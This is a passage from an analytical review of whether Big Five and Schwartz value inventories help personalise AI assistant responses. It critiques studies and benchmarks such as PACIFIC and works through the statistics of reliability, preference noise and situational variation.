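Here t(i,m) is 1 if message m to person i used the traits and 0 if it didn't, T(i) is the share of person i's messages that used them, and a(i) is the person's general tendency to rate high or low. β₁ shows whether people rate messages that used the traits higher than the other messages they received. β₂ shows whether people who happened to receive more of the messages that used the traits gave higher ratings overall. The actual model was an ordinal regression, which suits ratings on a seven-point scale.

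β₁ was indistinguishable from zero for all 17 outcomes and never larger than 0.07. On the usual logistic scale, an effect of that size would raise the chance of a favourable rating from 50 to about 52 per cent. None of the four methods did consistently better than the others, so more elaborate prompting or training didn't help either.

This is the most direct evidence so far that adding trait scores to a prompt does little for individual responses. But the versions without traits still had 20 details about the moment, which made them a strong baseline, and the traits may have changed the wording too little for anyone to notice. An average effect of zero could also hide gains for some people and losses for others. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a system that uses information closer to the task, such as the user's confidence about staying active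 and a short note on how they feel. By the principle of compatibility, this information should help more than Big Five scores.

β₂ tells a different story. People who received a larger share of trait-informed messages rated their messages as more personal, appropriate and professional, and 14 of the 17 outcomes showed a link of this kind. Hofer and colleagues suggest that personality matching may work through repeated exposure, in the way that rapport builds up between people.

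That reading is hard to accept. The shares ranged only from 40 to 57 per cent, a difference of four or five messages out of 26, yet the model predicts that ratings rise by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale across that range. A few extra messages seem unlikely to improve someone's view of the whole set when those messages were no better liked than the rest. Participants also rated everything in a single session, which left little time for rapport.

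The researchers also did not randomise the shares. These depended on which versions chose to send a message, and half the versions knew the person's traits when they chose. People whose profile and situation made a message seem welcome may also have tended to rate messages kindly. The researchers controlled for the Big Five and several features of the situation, and found only weak correlations between these and the shares, but other differences could remain. For most outcomes, more than half of the variation in ratings was between people, so even a slight imbalance in who received what could affect the results.

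Hofer and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call for field studies that randomise exposure. A simple version would send some people only trait-informed messages for several weeks and others only ordinary ones. If exposure matters, the first group should gradually rate its messages higher. A third group would receive messages based on another person's traits, to show whether any gain came from the match or just from a more distinctive style.

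## Benchmarks built from simulated users and questionnaire profiles

In the physical-activity study, adding Big Five scores to the prompt had no measurable effect on how people rated individual messages. On one recent benchmark, information about the same five traits raises a small model's accuracy by 37 percentage points. That benchmark has no real users, and a language model wrote both the preferences and the correct answers, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

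### A user written to fit a trait

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,200 pairs, each made up of a preference and a question it helps to answer. The pairs cover topics such as personal finance, medical care and gifts, with 120 for each of ten trait directions (high and low on each of the Big Five). Each question has four options, one that fits the preference and three that go against it. They prompted Gemini to write questions where a generic answer would probably go against the preference, so that a model couldn't do well just by giving sensible answers.

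In one pair for high extraversion, the invented user enjoys live music only from a standing area close to the stage, and the question is how best to get tickets for a city music festival. A language model also rated each option from 1 to 7 on all five traits, three of which are shown here.

| Option | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass for the pit in front of the stage | 7 | 4 | 1 |
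| Reserved grandstand seat with a distant view | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Cheaper, less crowded ticket in the upper levels | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| VIP package with a quiet private lounge | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The correct answer is the pit. The main test withholds the user's preference for standing areas and gives the model five of the user's preferences about other matters. The model has to work out the answer from those. If all five express high extraversion, a capable model can infer that this user likes crowds.

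For four of the traits, Zhao and colleagues assume that people want options that resemble them. For neuroticism, they assume that anxious people want safety, so an option with a high neuroticism rating is a safe one. An anxious traveller is supposed to prefer a three-hour layover, and a calm one a tight 45-minute connection. This assumption is plausible but may not hold. It also seemed reasonable to expect anxious students to want praise, yet the Japanese students in the neurotic cluster rated praise especially low on some criteria.

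In the festival item, an organised extravert would be drawn to the pit by one trait and to the reserved seat by the other. The benchmark doesn't resolve such conflicts because it gives each item only one target trait. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that classifying people as high or low on a trait is a simplification.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Guessing gives 25 per cent. The table shows accuracy for three of the four models tested.

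| Preferences in the prompt | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 51% | 38% |
| Five, from mixed traits | 29% | 64% | 62% |
| Five, all sharing the target trait | 63% | 98% | 99% |
| The same five and two unrelated ones | 62% | 95% | 98% |

The fourth model, Llama 3 8B, reached 89 per cent with matching preferences. In the last condition, the paper's figures for Llama and Gemma are identical on every trait, so one set is probably a copying error. Gemma scored 59 per cent when the researchers repeated the test on three subsets of the data, which suggests that the mistake is in Llama's row.

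Gemma's gain from mixed preferences is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 400 questions. The larger models gained much more. The mixed condition is the most realistic, because a real person's remarks reflect all five traits and much else. Giving Gemini 25 mixed preferences instead of five didn't help (60 per cent).

Zhao and colleagues take Gemma's 26 per cent as confirmation that the four options are equally attractive to someone who doesn't know the preference. But GPT-4o-mini got half the answers right without any preferences, so the items must contain some clue to the answer. The clue could be the order of the options. Gemini was prompted to write the matching option first, and the published example keeps that order, so a model that tends to pick the first option would do well unless the options were shuffled before the test. GPT-4o-mini had also screened the items,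 so the remaining ones may favour it.

A deployed system would not have trait labels for a user's past remarks. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a retriever, a search tool that picks which stored preferences go into the prompt. With a standard retriever, which looks for similar topics, Gemma's accuracy was 30 per cent. After they trained the retriever to match questions with preferences that had the same trait label, accuracy rose to 43 per cent.

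It is unclear what the retriever learned. A question about festival tickets can show that extraversion is relevant, but not whether the person asking is an extravert, which has to come from the stored preferences. If the store holds statements from both ends of the trait, the retriever can find the right end only through patterns in how Gemini words questions for high and low scorers, and real users' questions wouldn't have those patterns.

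### The answer key contains the link

In another test, Zhao and colleagues removed the preferences and gave the models only the user's trait labels and the trait ratings of the four options. Gemini still scored 98 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 97 per cent. A model can solve nearly every item by finding the option whose trait ratings match the user's labels.

The benchmark is circular as evidence about people because the researchers define the extraverted option as the correct answer for an extraverted user. The test creates each user by drawing statements with the same label, so the five preferences in the prompt and the sixth that the model has to guess don't come from a real person. In the preference equation, the test fixes W in advance and sets the error term to zero.

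A short calculation shows how little a high score guarantees. Suppose there are two options. Let a be how often a model picks the option that matches the user's trait, and q the share of real people who prefer the option that matches theirs. The model's accuracy with real people is then

a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

If a trait correlates .2 with the strength of a preference and the options are equally popular, people prefer the option that matches their trait about 56 per cent of the time (q ≈ .56). A model that identifies the matching option 99 per cent of the time (a = .99) would therefore predict people's choices correctly about 56 per cent of the time, and a model that always identified it would do no better. The benchmark roughly estimates a, but the case for using inventories depends on q.

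Knowing a is still useful, because if it is low, a model couldn't exploit the link even if the link were strong. Gemma showed one such weakness when it had to infer traits from preferences. It was right every time for people at the high end of a trait, but in only 0 to 40 per cent of cases for people at the low end. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models reluctant to describe users in unflattering terms. A system with that bias would tend to treat a user who likes routine as adventurous.

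They also ran the main test on PrefEval, an older benchmark whose preferences were not written around traits. Accuracy was 46 per cent with no preferences, 68 per cent with mixed ones and 83 per cent with matching ones. The paper calls the gain from mixed preferences "slight", but it is larger than the further gain from matching ones. The PrefEval result is better evidence because the trait labels were added after the preferences were written. However, PrefEval's users are also invented, and a language model assigned the labels. The result shows that language models consistently associate certain tastes with each other, but people may not share those associations.

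### Fifteen people and a 91 per cent approval rate

Zhao and colleagues checked their items with 15 annotators, including PhD students, engineers and data analysts. Each annotator filled in a Big Five questionnaire and received 25 pairs written for their dominant trait. In the first task, annotators chose the option that best fitted the stated preference, and they picked the official answer 78 per cent of the time. This tests whether the items make sense, but not whether the annotators share the preference.

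The annotators agreed with each other more than with the answer key. The reported Fleiss' kappa of .86 means that two annotators gave the same answer roughly nine times in ten, but they matched the key only 78 per cent of the time. They must therefore have agreed on a different option for about one question in six, so some of the official answers are probably wrong.

The second task comes closer to measuring response preferences. Annotators said whether they themselves preferred the official answer to the other three, and the approval rate was 91 per cent. But no one saw options written for a trait they lacked, so the study can't show how strongly the trait is linked to the preference. The link would be strong if only 30 per cent of people at the other end of the trait also approved, but the trait would hardly matter if 85 per cent did.

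It is also odd that people endorsed the official answer more often than they could match it to a preference printed beside it. If the task pointed out the official answer and asked for approval, some annotators may have just gone along with it. Showing introverts and extraverts the same festival question with no answer marked would have avoided this with little extra work.

### Real value profiles, invented dilemmas

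Poole and Jahanbakhsh remove part of the circularity by using real people's scores. They selected 152 profiles from the Portrait Values Questionnaire results of a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans. They took eight profiles for each of the 19 values that could rank highest, choosing profiles as different from each other as possible. People who put dominance first therefore get the same weight as people who put caring first, however rare they are in the full sample. The averages show how well a method works across varied profiles, which may differ from how much a typical user would gain.

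A language model wrote the 1,501 dilemmas as first-person requests for advice, each setting two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other. Other models checked that both sides were defensible. The main test used 132 dilemmas, one for each pair of values, with all 152 profiles.

In one scenario, a photographer or film-maker has won a funded six-month residency to document street vendors. The same person organises medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and feeds a sister's newborn twins in the late evening. The user in this example gives high priority to achievement, self-direction and resources, moderate priority to dependability and about average priority to caring. With invented scores that fit this description, the selection rule works as follows:

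| Value | User's centred score | Relevance to the request | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Self-direction | +1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | +0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Resources | +1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Caring | +0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The system targets achievement and self-direction, the two values with the highest products. It also tells the model to give less weight to up to two relevant values that the user scores below their own average. A small change in the relevance labels can change which values the system targets. If the labelling model had labelled self-direction only partly relevant, its product would have been 0.60, and dependability would have replaced it.

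The model advised this user to stay at home, both without personal information and with the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Every version that used the value scores recommended the residency.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompting with two stronger methods, activation steering and fine-tuning. Activation steering calculates how a model's internal state differs between responses that express a value and responses that don't, then adds that difference to the state while the model writes. For fine-tuning, they trained a small add-on to the model for each value, using similar pairs of responses. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each response expressed each value. The main score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile, across the values relevant to the scenario. It is 1 if the values are in the same order in both, and about 0 if the two orders are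 unrelated.

| What Llama 3.1 8B received | Correlation with profile | Logic, rated by AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | .13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | .29 | 3.64 |
| The two target values in the prompt | .37 | 3.81 |
| Steering alone | .34 | 3.46 |
| Fine-tuning alone | .38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and target values in the prompt | .48 | 3.16 |
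| Fine-tuning and target values in the prompt | .52 | 3.41 |

Demographics added little or nothing, much as in the rating data. Giving the model two relevant values worked better than giving it all 19, and the same order appeared with two other models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correlations were .06 with no personal information, .07 with demographics, .21 with all 19 values and .35 with the two relevant ones. A developer who has already decided to use value scores can expect better results from selecting the relevant ones.

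The methods worked less well for people who put dominance first. Even with fine-tuning and prompting together, the correlation was .41 for this group, compared with .57 for people who put caring first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it is hard to shift models away from their cautious, considerate defaults.

Every scenario contains a conflict between values, but such conflicts are rare in ordinary use. Of the 10,000 opening messages that Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled, only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained a value conflict (25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 35 per cent). If value scores raised the chance of choosing the better response by ten percentage points for each of those 23 messages, they would improve about two responses in 10,000.

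Poole and Jahanbakhsh call the estimate conservative, because conflicts can also come up later in a conversation or within a practical task. The messages come from a dataset published in 2024, and people may well ask for advice more often now. These requests also matter far more to the person than most others. But the figures limit how much a value profile could improve an assistant that people mainly use for other things.

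### Consistency with a profile is a different outcome

This evaluation uses the profile both to determine which values the model should express and to judge the response. A model that follows instructions will therefore score higher almost automatically, whether or not users like the advice.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose this measure because, they argue, users who judge whether a response reflects their values will also react to other qualities that change with personalisation. This concern is fair, since steering made the responses less logical according to the AI judge, and users might reject a response for its poor reasoning even if it reflected their values.

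But users would react to those qualities in practice too. Worse reasoning makes the personalised response less appealing to nearly everyone, whatever their values, so the benefit of a value match has to outweigh that loss. As with the mirror personas, a simple remedy is to have each person compare a response built from their own profile with one built by the same method from someone else's.

The researchers came close to running this test. In two validation studies, 52 and 51 people filled in the values questionnaire and then read responses to scenarios selected using their scores. The first group rated the logic, and the second rated how strongly each response expressed certain values. The researchers told both groups to ignore whether they agreed with the advice, and didn't ask either group which response they would rather have received.

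The human ratings still help in judging the AI scores. People rated logic at 4.10 on average for ordinary responses and 3.88 for fine-tuning with prompting, a smaller drop than the AI judge found. They also noticed little extra emphasis on the target values, even though prompting nearly tripled the correlation with the profile. Ratings of emphasis may miss part of the change, because a response can discuss achievement at length and then recommend staying at home. A reader would notice if the recommendation itself changed, as it did for the residency.

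### People who read responses built from their own scores

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) is the closest existing test with real people. Its 20 participants completed the 57-item values questionnaire and chatted casually with a bot for about a month. A language model then answered five questions as if it were the participant, including one about the responsibilities of the wealthy and three that participants had written. It wrote four versions of each answer, and participants rated how much each was "like me" from 1 to 6 without knowing how the model had produced it.

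| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's value scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| A random persona | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

This study includes the mismatched comparison that the PACIFIC check lacked, and the differences are large. A model given only nineteen numbers wrote answers that people recognised as close to their own views. These answers did almost as well as answers based on a month of chats, although some participants found them unspecific. In a separate blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the chart of their questionnaire scores to one that an AI had inferred from their chats.

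This result is weaker evidence about individual differences than it seems. Hardly anyone would call the opposite persona "like me", which was also the problem with the inverse personas in the chatbot experiments. The random persona is a better comparison, but it wasn't based on another participant's scores. The 20 participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, so they may have had similar values. A friend's profile might have scored nearly as well. Yun and colleagues also asked about resemblance, not about which answer people would want from an assistant.

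*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) describes a design that would suit a larger test. Participants completed a 40-item values questionnaire and then chose between actions in about 110 scenarios, balanced across the ten original values. The researchers correlated each person's questionnaire scores with how often they chose actions expressing each value. Replacing the actions with AI responses would make this a direct test of preferences, if the analysis also compared each person's choices with other people's scores.

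Some evidence already suggests that responses written to express a value don't reliably appeal to people who hold it. Before building its dataset, *Value Portrait* tested 80 GPT-4o responses, each written to express one Schwartz value. People rated them in the same way as the dataset's final responses, and only nine had ratings that correlated at least .3 with the raters' scores for the intended value.

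One failed response was meant to express power. It answered a question about loneliness by recommending connections with "influential circles", which the team thought too forced for people to relate to. A plainer suggestion to contact family, old friends or colleagues did correlate with power (.37), and negatively with benevolence (−.34). A system that judged by the wording would probably have labelled that suggestion benevolent and shown it to the wrong people.

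The pattern for that one response could be chance, because only about 46 people rated each response in the dataset. Of the 7,800 correlations between responses and traits or values, 836 passed the threshold, and chance alone would produce roughly 340. Real but weak correlations can also miss the threshold. If about 46 people also rated each of the 80 responses, and every response's ratings had the same true correlation with the intended value, the nine that passed would suggest a correlation of about .12. If preferences followed the same pattern, using value scores to choose between two equally popular responses would identify the preferred one about 54 per cent of the time.

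## How repeatable inventory scores and preferences are

A correlation as weak as .12 could mean that traits have little to do with which responses people prefer, or that one of the two measurements is too noisy to show a stronger link. Researchers can separate these explanations by measuring both inventory scores and preferences twice, because either could change within a few days.

### Scores over weeks

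Test-retest reliability, the correlation between two measurements of the same people at different times, is fairly high for the Big Five. Across 848 published coefficients, it averages .76 for extraversion, .75 for emotional stability, .72 for conscientiousness, .71 for openness and .69 for agreeableness. The exact length of a short interval matters little, since one long questionnaire was about as reliable after two months as after two weeks. Single items are less repeatable, with a typical correlation of .70 after a day and .63 after four weeks.

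Several of the studies of recommenders and AI responses used very short scales. When Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann retested people after about six weeks, the average correlation was .72 for their ten-item scale and .80 for the 44-item BFI. Random error shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of the reliability, so switching from the long form to the short one would only reduce an observed correlation from .20 to .19. A bigger weakness of the ten-item scale is that its two items per trait can miss much of what the trait covers, even if people answer them the same way both times.

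Schwartz questionnaires have much less retest evidence. The PVQ-RR measures each value with only three items, so the repeatability of a single score is probably closer to that of a very short personality scale than to that of the full BFI.

Centring can also lower the correlation between two sittings. Suppose 30 per cent of the variation in raw ratings of a value comes from people's habit of marking high or low, 40 per cent from real differences in priorities and 30 per cent from chance. The habit and the priorities are both stable between sittings, so raw scores correlate .70. Centring removes the habit, leaving 40 parts priority to 30 parts chance, and the correlation falls to .57. A developer who relied on the raw figure would overestimate the reliability of the centred scores.

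### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's level

A high retest correlation means that people kept their rank in the group, but their scores may still have changed. If everyone in a sample scored half a point higher on emotional stability the second time, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly.

A system that stores a personality score for years relies on the trait staying stable. Adults' trait scores typically correlate around .6 or .7 over several years. *Personality Stability and Change*, a meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues, found that the stability of people's rank order increases until about age 25 and then levels off. Average trait levels keep changing after that, and emotional stability in particular tends to rise through adulthood. A developer who compared 50-year-olds' answers with student averages would therefore classify many of them as unusually calm when they are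 typical for their age.

The meta-analysis also found that facets are less stable than broad traits. This slightly reduces the advantage that narrower scores had in Stewart and colleagues' data, at least for a system that gives the inventory once and keeps the answers.

### Rating the same film twice

Preferences are harder to repeat. In re-rating experiments with films, the root mean square difference between a person's two ratings of the same film ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars. (This is a typical gap in which large differences count extra.)

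That inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. If each rating is the person's real liking plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two ratings has variance 2σ², so σ is the observed gap divided by √2, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Even perfect estimates of everyone's real liking would miss their next ratings by that much on average.

Recommender researchers call this limit the magic barrier. The Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009, was a contest to predict film ratings, and the winning system had an error of about 0.86 stars. If Netflix users were as inconsistent as the people in these experiments, between a fifth and almost half of the system's squared error came from noise that no method could predict, even with a personality questionnaire.

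One way to reduce noise in people's ratings is to ask them to rate the same items again. In *Rate it again* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol, Tintarev and Oliver did this before making recommendations, according to the abstract in ACM RecSys' conference programme (*Session*). Cleaner data help a system learn what a person likes, but the person's next rating will still contain error.

### Labelling the same text twice

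People's judgements of text also change over time. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 American crowdworkers label 50 short texts for each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Overall, they gave the same label 74 per cent of the time, ranging from 69 per cent for judging sentiment to 81 per cent for deciding whether an expression referred to anything. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

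When people judged whether a text was offensive, they agreed with their own earlier answer 74.4 per cent of the time and with another person 68.3 per cent of the time. They therefore disagreed with themselves about four-fifths as often as they disagreed with each other.

The gap between the two rates measures how much people really differ. Let p be a person's chance of calling a given text offensive. Two answers from that person match with probability

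p² + (1 − p)²

If we average this over people and subtract the rate at which two different people match, we get twice the variance of p. A gap of 6.1 percentage points means p has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across people. So people do differ, but a researcher who saw only the 32 per cent disagreement between people would badly overestimate how much.

### The same AI responses three days later

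*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a retest of people's choices between AI responses. Participants supplied questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and a model answered each question twice, once using stored facts about the person and once without them. Participants rated which response they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. With the ordinary prompt, they preferred the response that used the stored facts in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the response without them in 41.9 per cent.

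Ten participants rejudged 75 of the same pairs after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval is about 57 to 77 per cent, but the true uncertainty is larger because the judgements came from only ten people.

Agreement might be lower on typical pairs. A language model had screened each person's 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to the stored facts. Participants had also expressed a preference the first time on all 75 repeated pairs. But switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals.

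Close pairs explain only part of the inconsistency.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 12 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 12 |

Half of the changes came from pairs where the person had first called one response much better. The difference between the two rates is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p ≈ .17).

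A larger study of a different kind of choice gives better evidence that people answer less consistently when the options are close. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when their own apparent priorities ranked the two patients closer together. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead used people's own reports of how strong their preference was, which may be a rougher measure of closeness. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had already used this design on a smaller scale, repeating kidney decisions on ten occasions over two weeks.

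The two measures of consistency can be converted into each other. If each answer differs from a person's usual one with probability .20, two answers match with probability .8² + .2² = .68. People were therefore about as consistent when choosing between AI responses as they were in the hardest kidney decisions.

Some of the changes in people's choices in the kidney study were not random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to simplify how they decided, for example by considering fewer features of the patients. A system that treated every change as noise would miss these shifts in how people decide.

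### Inconsistency within one sitting

People's stated preferences are somewhat inconsistent even within a single trial. In PRISM-X, participants rated four models from 0 to 100 and also ranked them in the same trial. Kirk and colleagues found that the highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8 per cent of trials. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was .57, which means that ratings and rankings put roughly 79 per cent of pairs in the same order. Some apparent changes of mind after three days may therefore reflect difficulty in expressing a preference at all.

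PRISM also contains accidental repeats, where the same person rated nearly the same exchange more than once. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 such pairs. In 136 of them (20 per cent), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. The paper also reports that the typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their own pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall 20 per cent unless a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

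A person's rating of a response can change for reasons that wouldn't change which response they choose, such as a harsher mood or a better response shown next to it. But many of the inconsistencies probably occur because people have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that 25 concerned content, such as greetings, that gave people no real basis for a preference.

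People may not remember even a clear choice between two AI responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two responses and then explain why. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91 per cent of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected text. This suggests that people seldom become strongly attached to one of two unfamiliar texts. It doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if asked again, because the page showed only one response and they may have forgotten which was which.

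Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants their own statements from about two years earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. But Wu's result suggests that people who will defend a response they rejected may also endorse an old statement simply because they are told it is theirs. When participants could edit their statements, 47 per cent did, mostly making small changes. Showing some participants a stranger's statement would have helped show how much of the agreement came from widespread wishes, such as accuracy and honesty.

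### The best accuracy a predictor could reach

The highest accuracy a system could reach can be above the 68 per cent repeat rate, because a prediction only has to name the response that the person picks more often, while the repeat rate compares two noisy answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* treats a repeat rate as this kind of limit when it describes its model's 72.8 per cent accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9 per cent at which people repeated them.

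If someone picks response A 80 per cent of the time whenever they see a certain pair, two of their answers match 68 per cent of the time, but a system that always predicts A is right 80 per cent of the time. At the other extreme, people may be certain about 36 per cent of pairs and pick at random on the rest. Their answers again match 68 per cent of the time, and now no system can exceed 68 per cent. For a repeat rate R, the best possible accuracy lies between

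R and 1/2 + √(2R − 1)/2

This ignores ties and assumes people don't remember their first answer. For strong preferences, the range is 74 to 85 per cent. The model reached 72.8 per cent with a single set of weights, learned from other participants, for features such as headings, length and whether the response made unjustified assumptions about the user. By this estimate, everything else about the pair and the person, including any inventory score, could add roughly 1 to 12 percentage points.

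Trait correlations of .1 to .3 imply 53 to 60 per cent accuracy in predicting which of two equally popular responses a person will choose. Accuracy could be much higher before noise in people's choices limited it, so that noise can't be the main reason that traits predict choices so poorly.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

Psychologists express the effect of noise with the attenuation formula:

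observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of preference)

The formula follows from assuming that each measurement is a true value plus random error unrelated to anything else. The error doesn't change the covariance between score and preference, but it adds variance to both. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the added variance lowers it. If only 70 per cent of a score's variance is true, error makes the score's standard deviation 1/√.70 times as large, which multiplies the correlation by √.70.

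For the reliability of a preference, the three-day retest suggests a value of about .5. By the formula that converts correlations into correct guesses, two measurements that fall on the same side 68 per cent of the time correlate .54. With a score reliability of .70, a preference reliability of .50 and a true correlation of .30, the observed correlation is

.30 × √(.70 × .50) ≈ .18

The next table varies the two reliabilities while keeping the true correlation at .30. The last column assumes two equally popular responses.

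| Measurements | Reliability of score | Reliability of preference | Observed r | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questionnaire, one judgement | .70 | .50 | .18 | 56% |
| Longer questionnaire, one judgement | .80 | .50 | .19 | 56% |
| Error-free questionnaire, one judgement | 1 | .50 | .21 | 57% |
| Short questionnaire, average of four judgements of the same pair | .70 | .80 | .22 | 57% |
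| Short questionnaire, error-free preference | .70 | 1 | .25 | 58% |
| No error in either | 1 | 1 | .30 | 60% |

Even a perfect questionnaire would raise the share of correct guesses by only about one percentage point, because most of the noise is in the preferences.

Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse and report the true correlation instead of the observed one. Here that would turn .18 into .30, but a developer shouldn't expect the benefit of a .30 correlation, because the system has to use the measured score, errors included. Correcting only for noise in the preference, which gives .25, is easier to defend. If a momentary slip makes someone pick the response they usually like less, the developer would rather match their usual preference. Neither correction changes a correlation of zero, and dividing an uncertain estimate by .59 makes it more uncertain.

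### Averages and the next choice

How much averaging helps, in the way Epstein described, depends on whether it covers the same pair of responses or different ones.

Suppose people choose between a warm reply and a brisk one in many different pairs, and that 10 per cent of the variation between people's choices reflects a general taste for warmth, 40 per cent a repeatable liking for the particular reply, and 50 per cent momentary noise. Asking about the same pair several times averages out only the noise. Asking about many different pairs also averages out the likings for particular replies, leaving the general taste.

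A single choice measures general taste with a reliability of only .10, so no predictor of that taste can correlate above √.10 ≈ .32 with a single choice. Averaging 100 choices raises the reliability to .92 and the limit to .96.

A user's general taste correlates only .32 with their next choice, so even a developer who knew that taste perfectly would pick the reply the user prefers about 60 per cent of the time.

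### Why a stable score is not enough

A developer needs a reasonably stable score, because random changes from week to week would also change the responses a user received. Big Five scores are stable enough over weeks and, to a lesser extent, over years. But reliability and the true correlation are separate terms in the attenuation formula, and a high value for one implies nothing about the other. Adult height is more repeatable than any personality score, yet few people would expect it to predict who wants brisk replies. In Fernández-Tobías and colleagues' Facebook data, a few single choices were more useful than the questionnaire, even though single choices are less repeatable than trait scores.

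Researchers could measure the missing link between inventory scores and lasting individual taste by repeating *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s retest with several hundred people who had also filled in an inventory. If everyone judged the same pairs twice, the gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others would measure how much lasting individual taste there was. The researchers could then test how much of that taste the inventory scores predicted.

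## How much the same person varies from one situation to the next

A person's choices vary partly by chance and partly with the situation. Someone may reliably want a warm reply about a quarrel with a friend and a curt one about a spreadsheet. A questionnaire gives that person one agreeableness score for both requests, so it can't predict the difference. Psychologists have measured how much people's behaviour changes between situations, and a few recent studies have started to do the same for reactions to AI assistants.

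### One person's behaviour over two weeks

*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) describes three studies in which people rated how extraverted, agreeable and so on they were being at that moment, several times a day over two to three weeks of everyday life. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait.

Fleeson's later summary, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), reports that one person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from each other. It varied about as much as that person's emotions, which most people think of as temporary. Yet people's averages were stable, with a correlation of around .9 between one week and another.

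A larger study, *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?*, followed more than 900 people for six days and found much the same. Differences between people accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in momentary extraversion and 26 per cent in agreeableness and neuroticism. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a range of 18 to 33 per cent for the Big Five. The rest is variation within people, though some of it must be error in the ratings. The figures also depend on the wording of the items, since people move between "quiet" and "talkative" more readily than between "distrustful" and "trusting".

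Averaging explains how behaviour can vary so much while the weekly averages hardly change. If 20 per cent of the variation is between people, two single reports by the same person correlate .20. The averages of two sets of n reports correlate

n × .20 / (1 + (n − 1) × .20)

Five reports a day make 35 a week, and the averages from two such weeks correlate at 7/7.8 = .90. But even a perfect measure of someone's average would correlate only √.20 ≈ .45 with their behaviour at a given moment.

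A trait score can still be useful when a person's behaviour varies between situations. Nearly everyone talks less in a seminar than at a party. If everyone changed by the same amount, the most talkative person at the party would also be the most talkative in the seminar, and an extraversion score would predict who talks most in both. In the studies Mischel reviewed in 1968, however, the correlation between people's behaviour in two situations was no higher than about .3 to .4. People keep their rank only to a limited degree, so they must be changing by different amounts.

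If all users want shorter AI answers about spreadsheets, a developer can shorten those answers for everyone, and a trait may still predict who wants the shortest. A general trait score becomes less accurate only when users' preferences change by different amounts or in different directions from one topic to another.

### If-then patterns

When people change rank between situations, the cause could be random fluctuation or a stable personal pattern. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a study designed to tell these apart. Researchers observed children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child reacted in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them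 a time out.

The researchers standardised behaviour within each situation, so that a score of 0 was typical for that situation. This removed the shifts between situations that all children shared. They then split each child's encounters into two sets and correlated the child's pattern across the five situations in one set with the pattern in the other. If the remaining variation were noise, these correlations would average zero.

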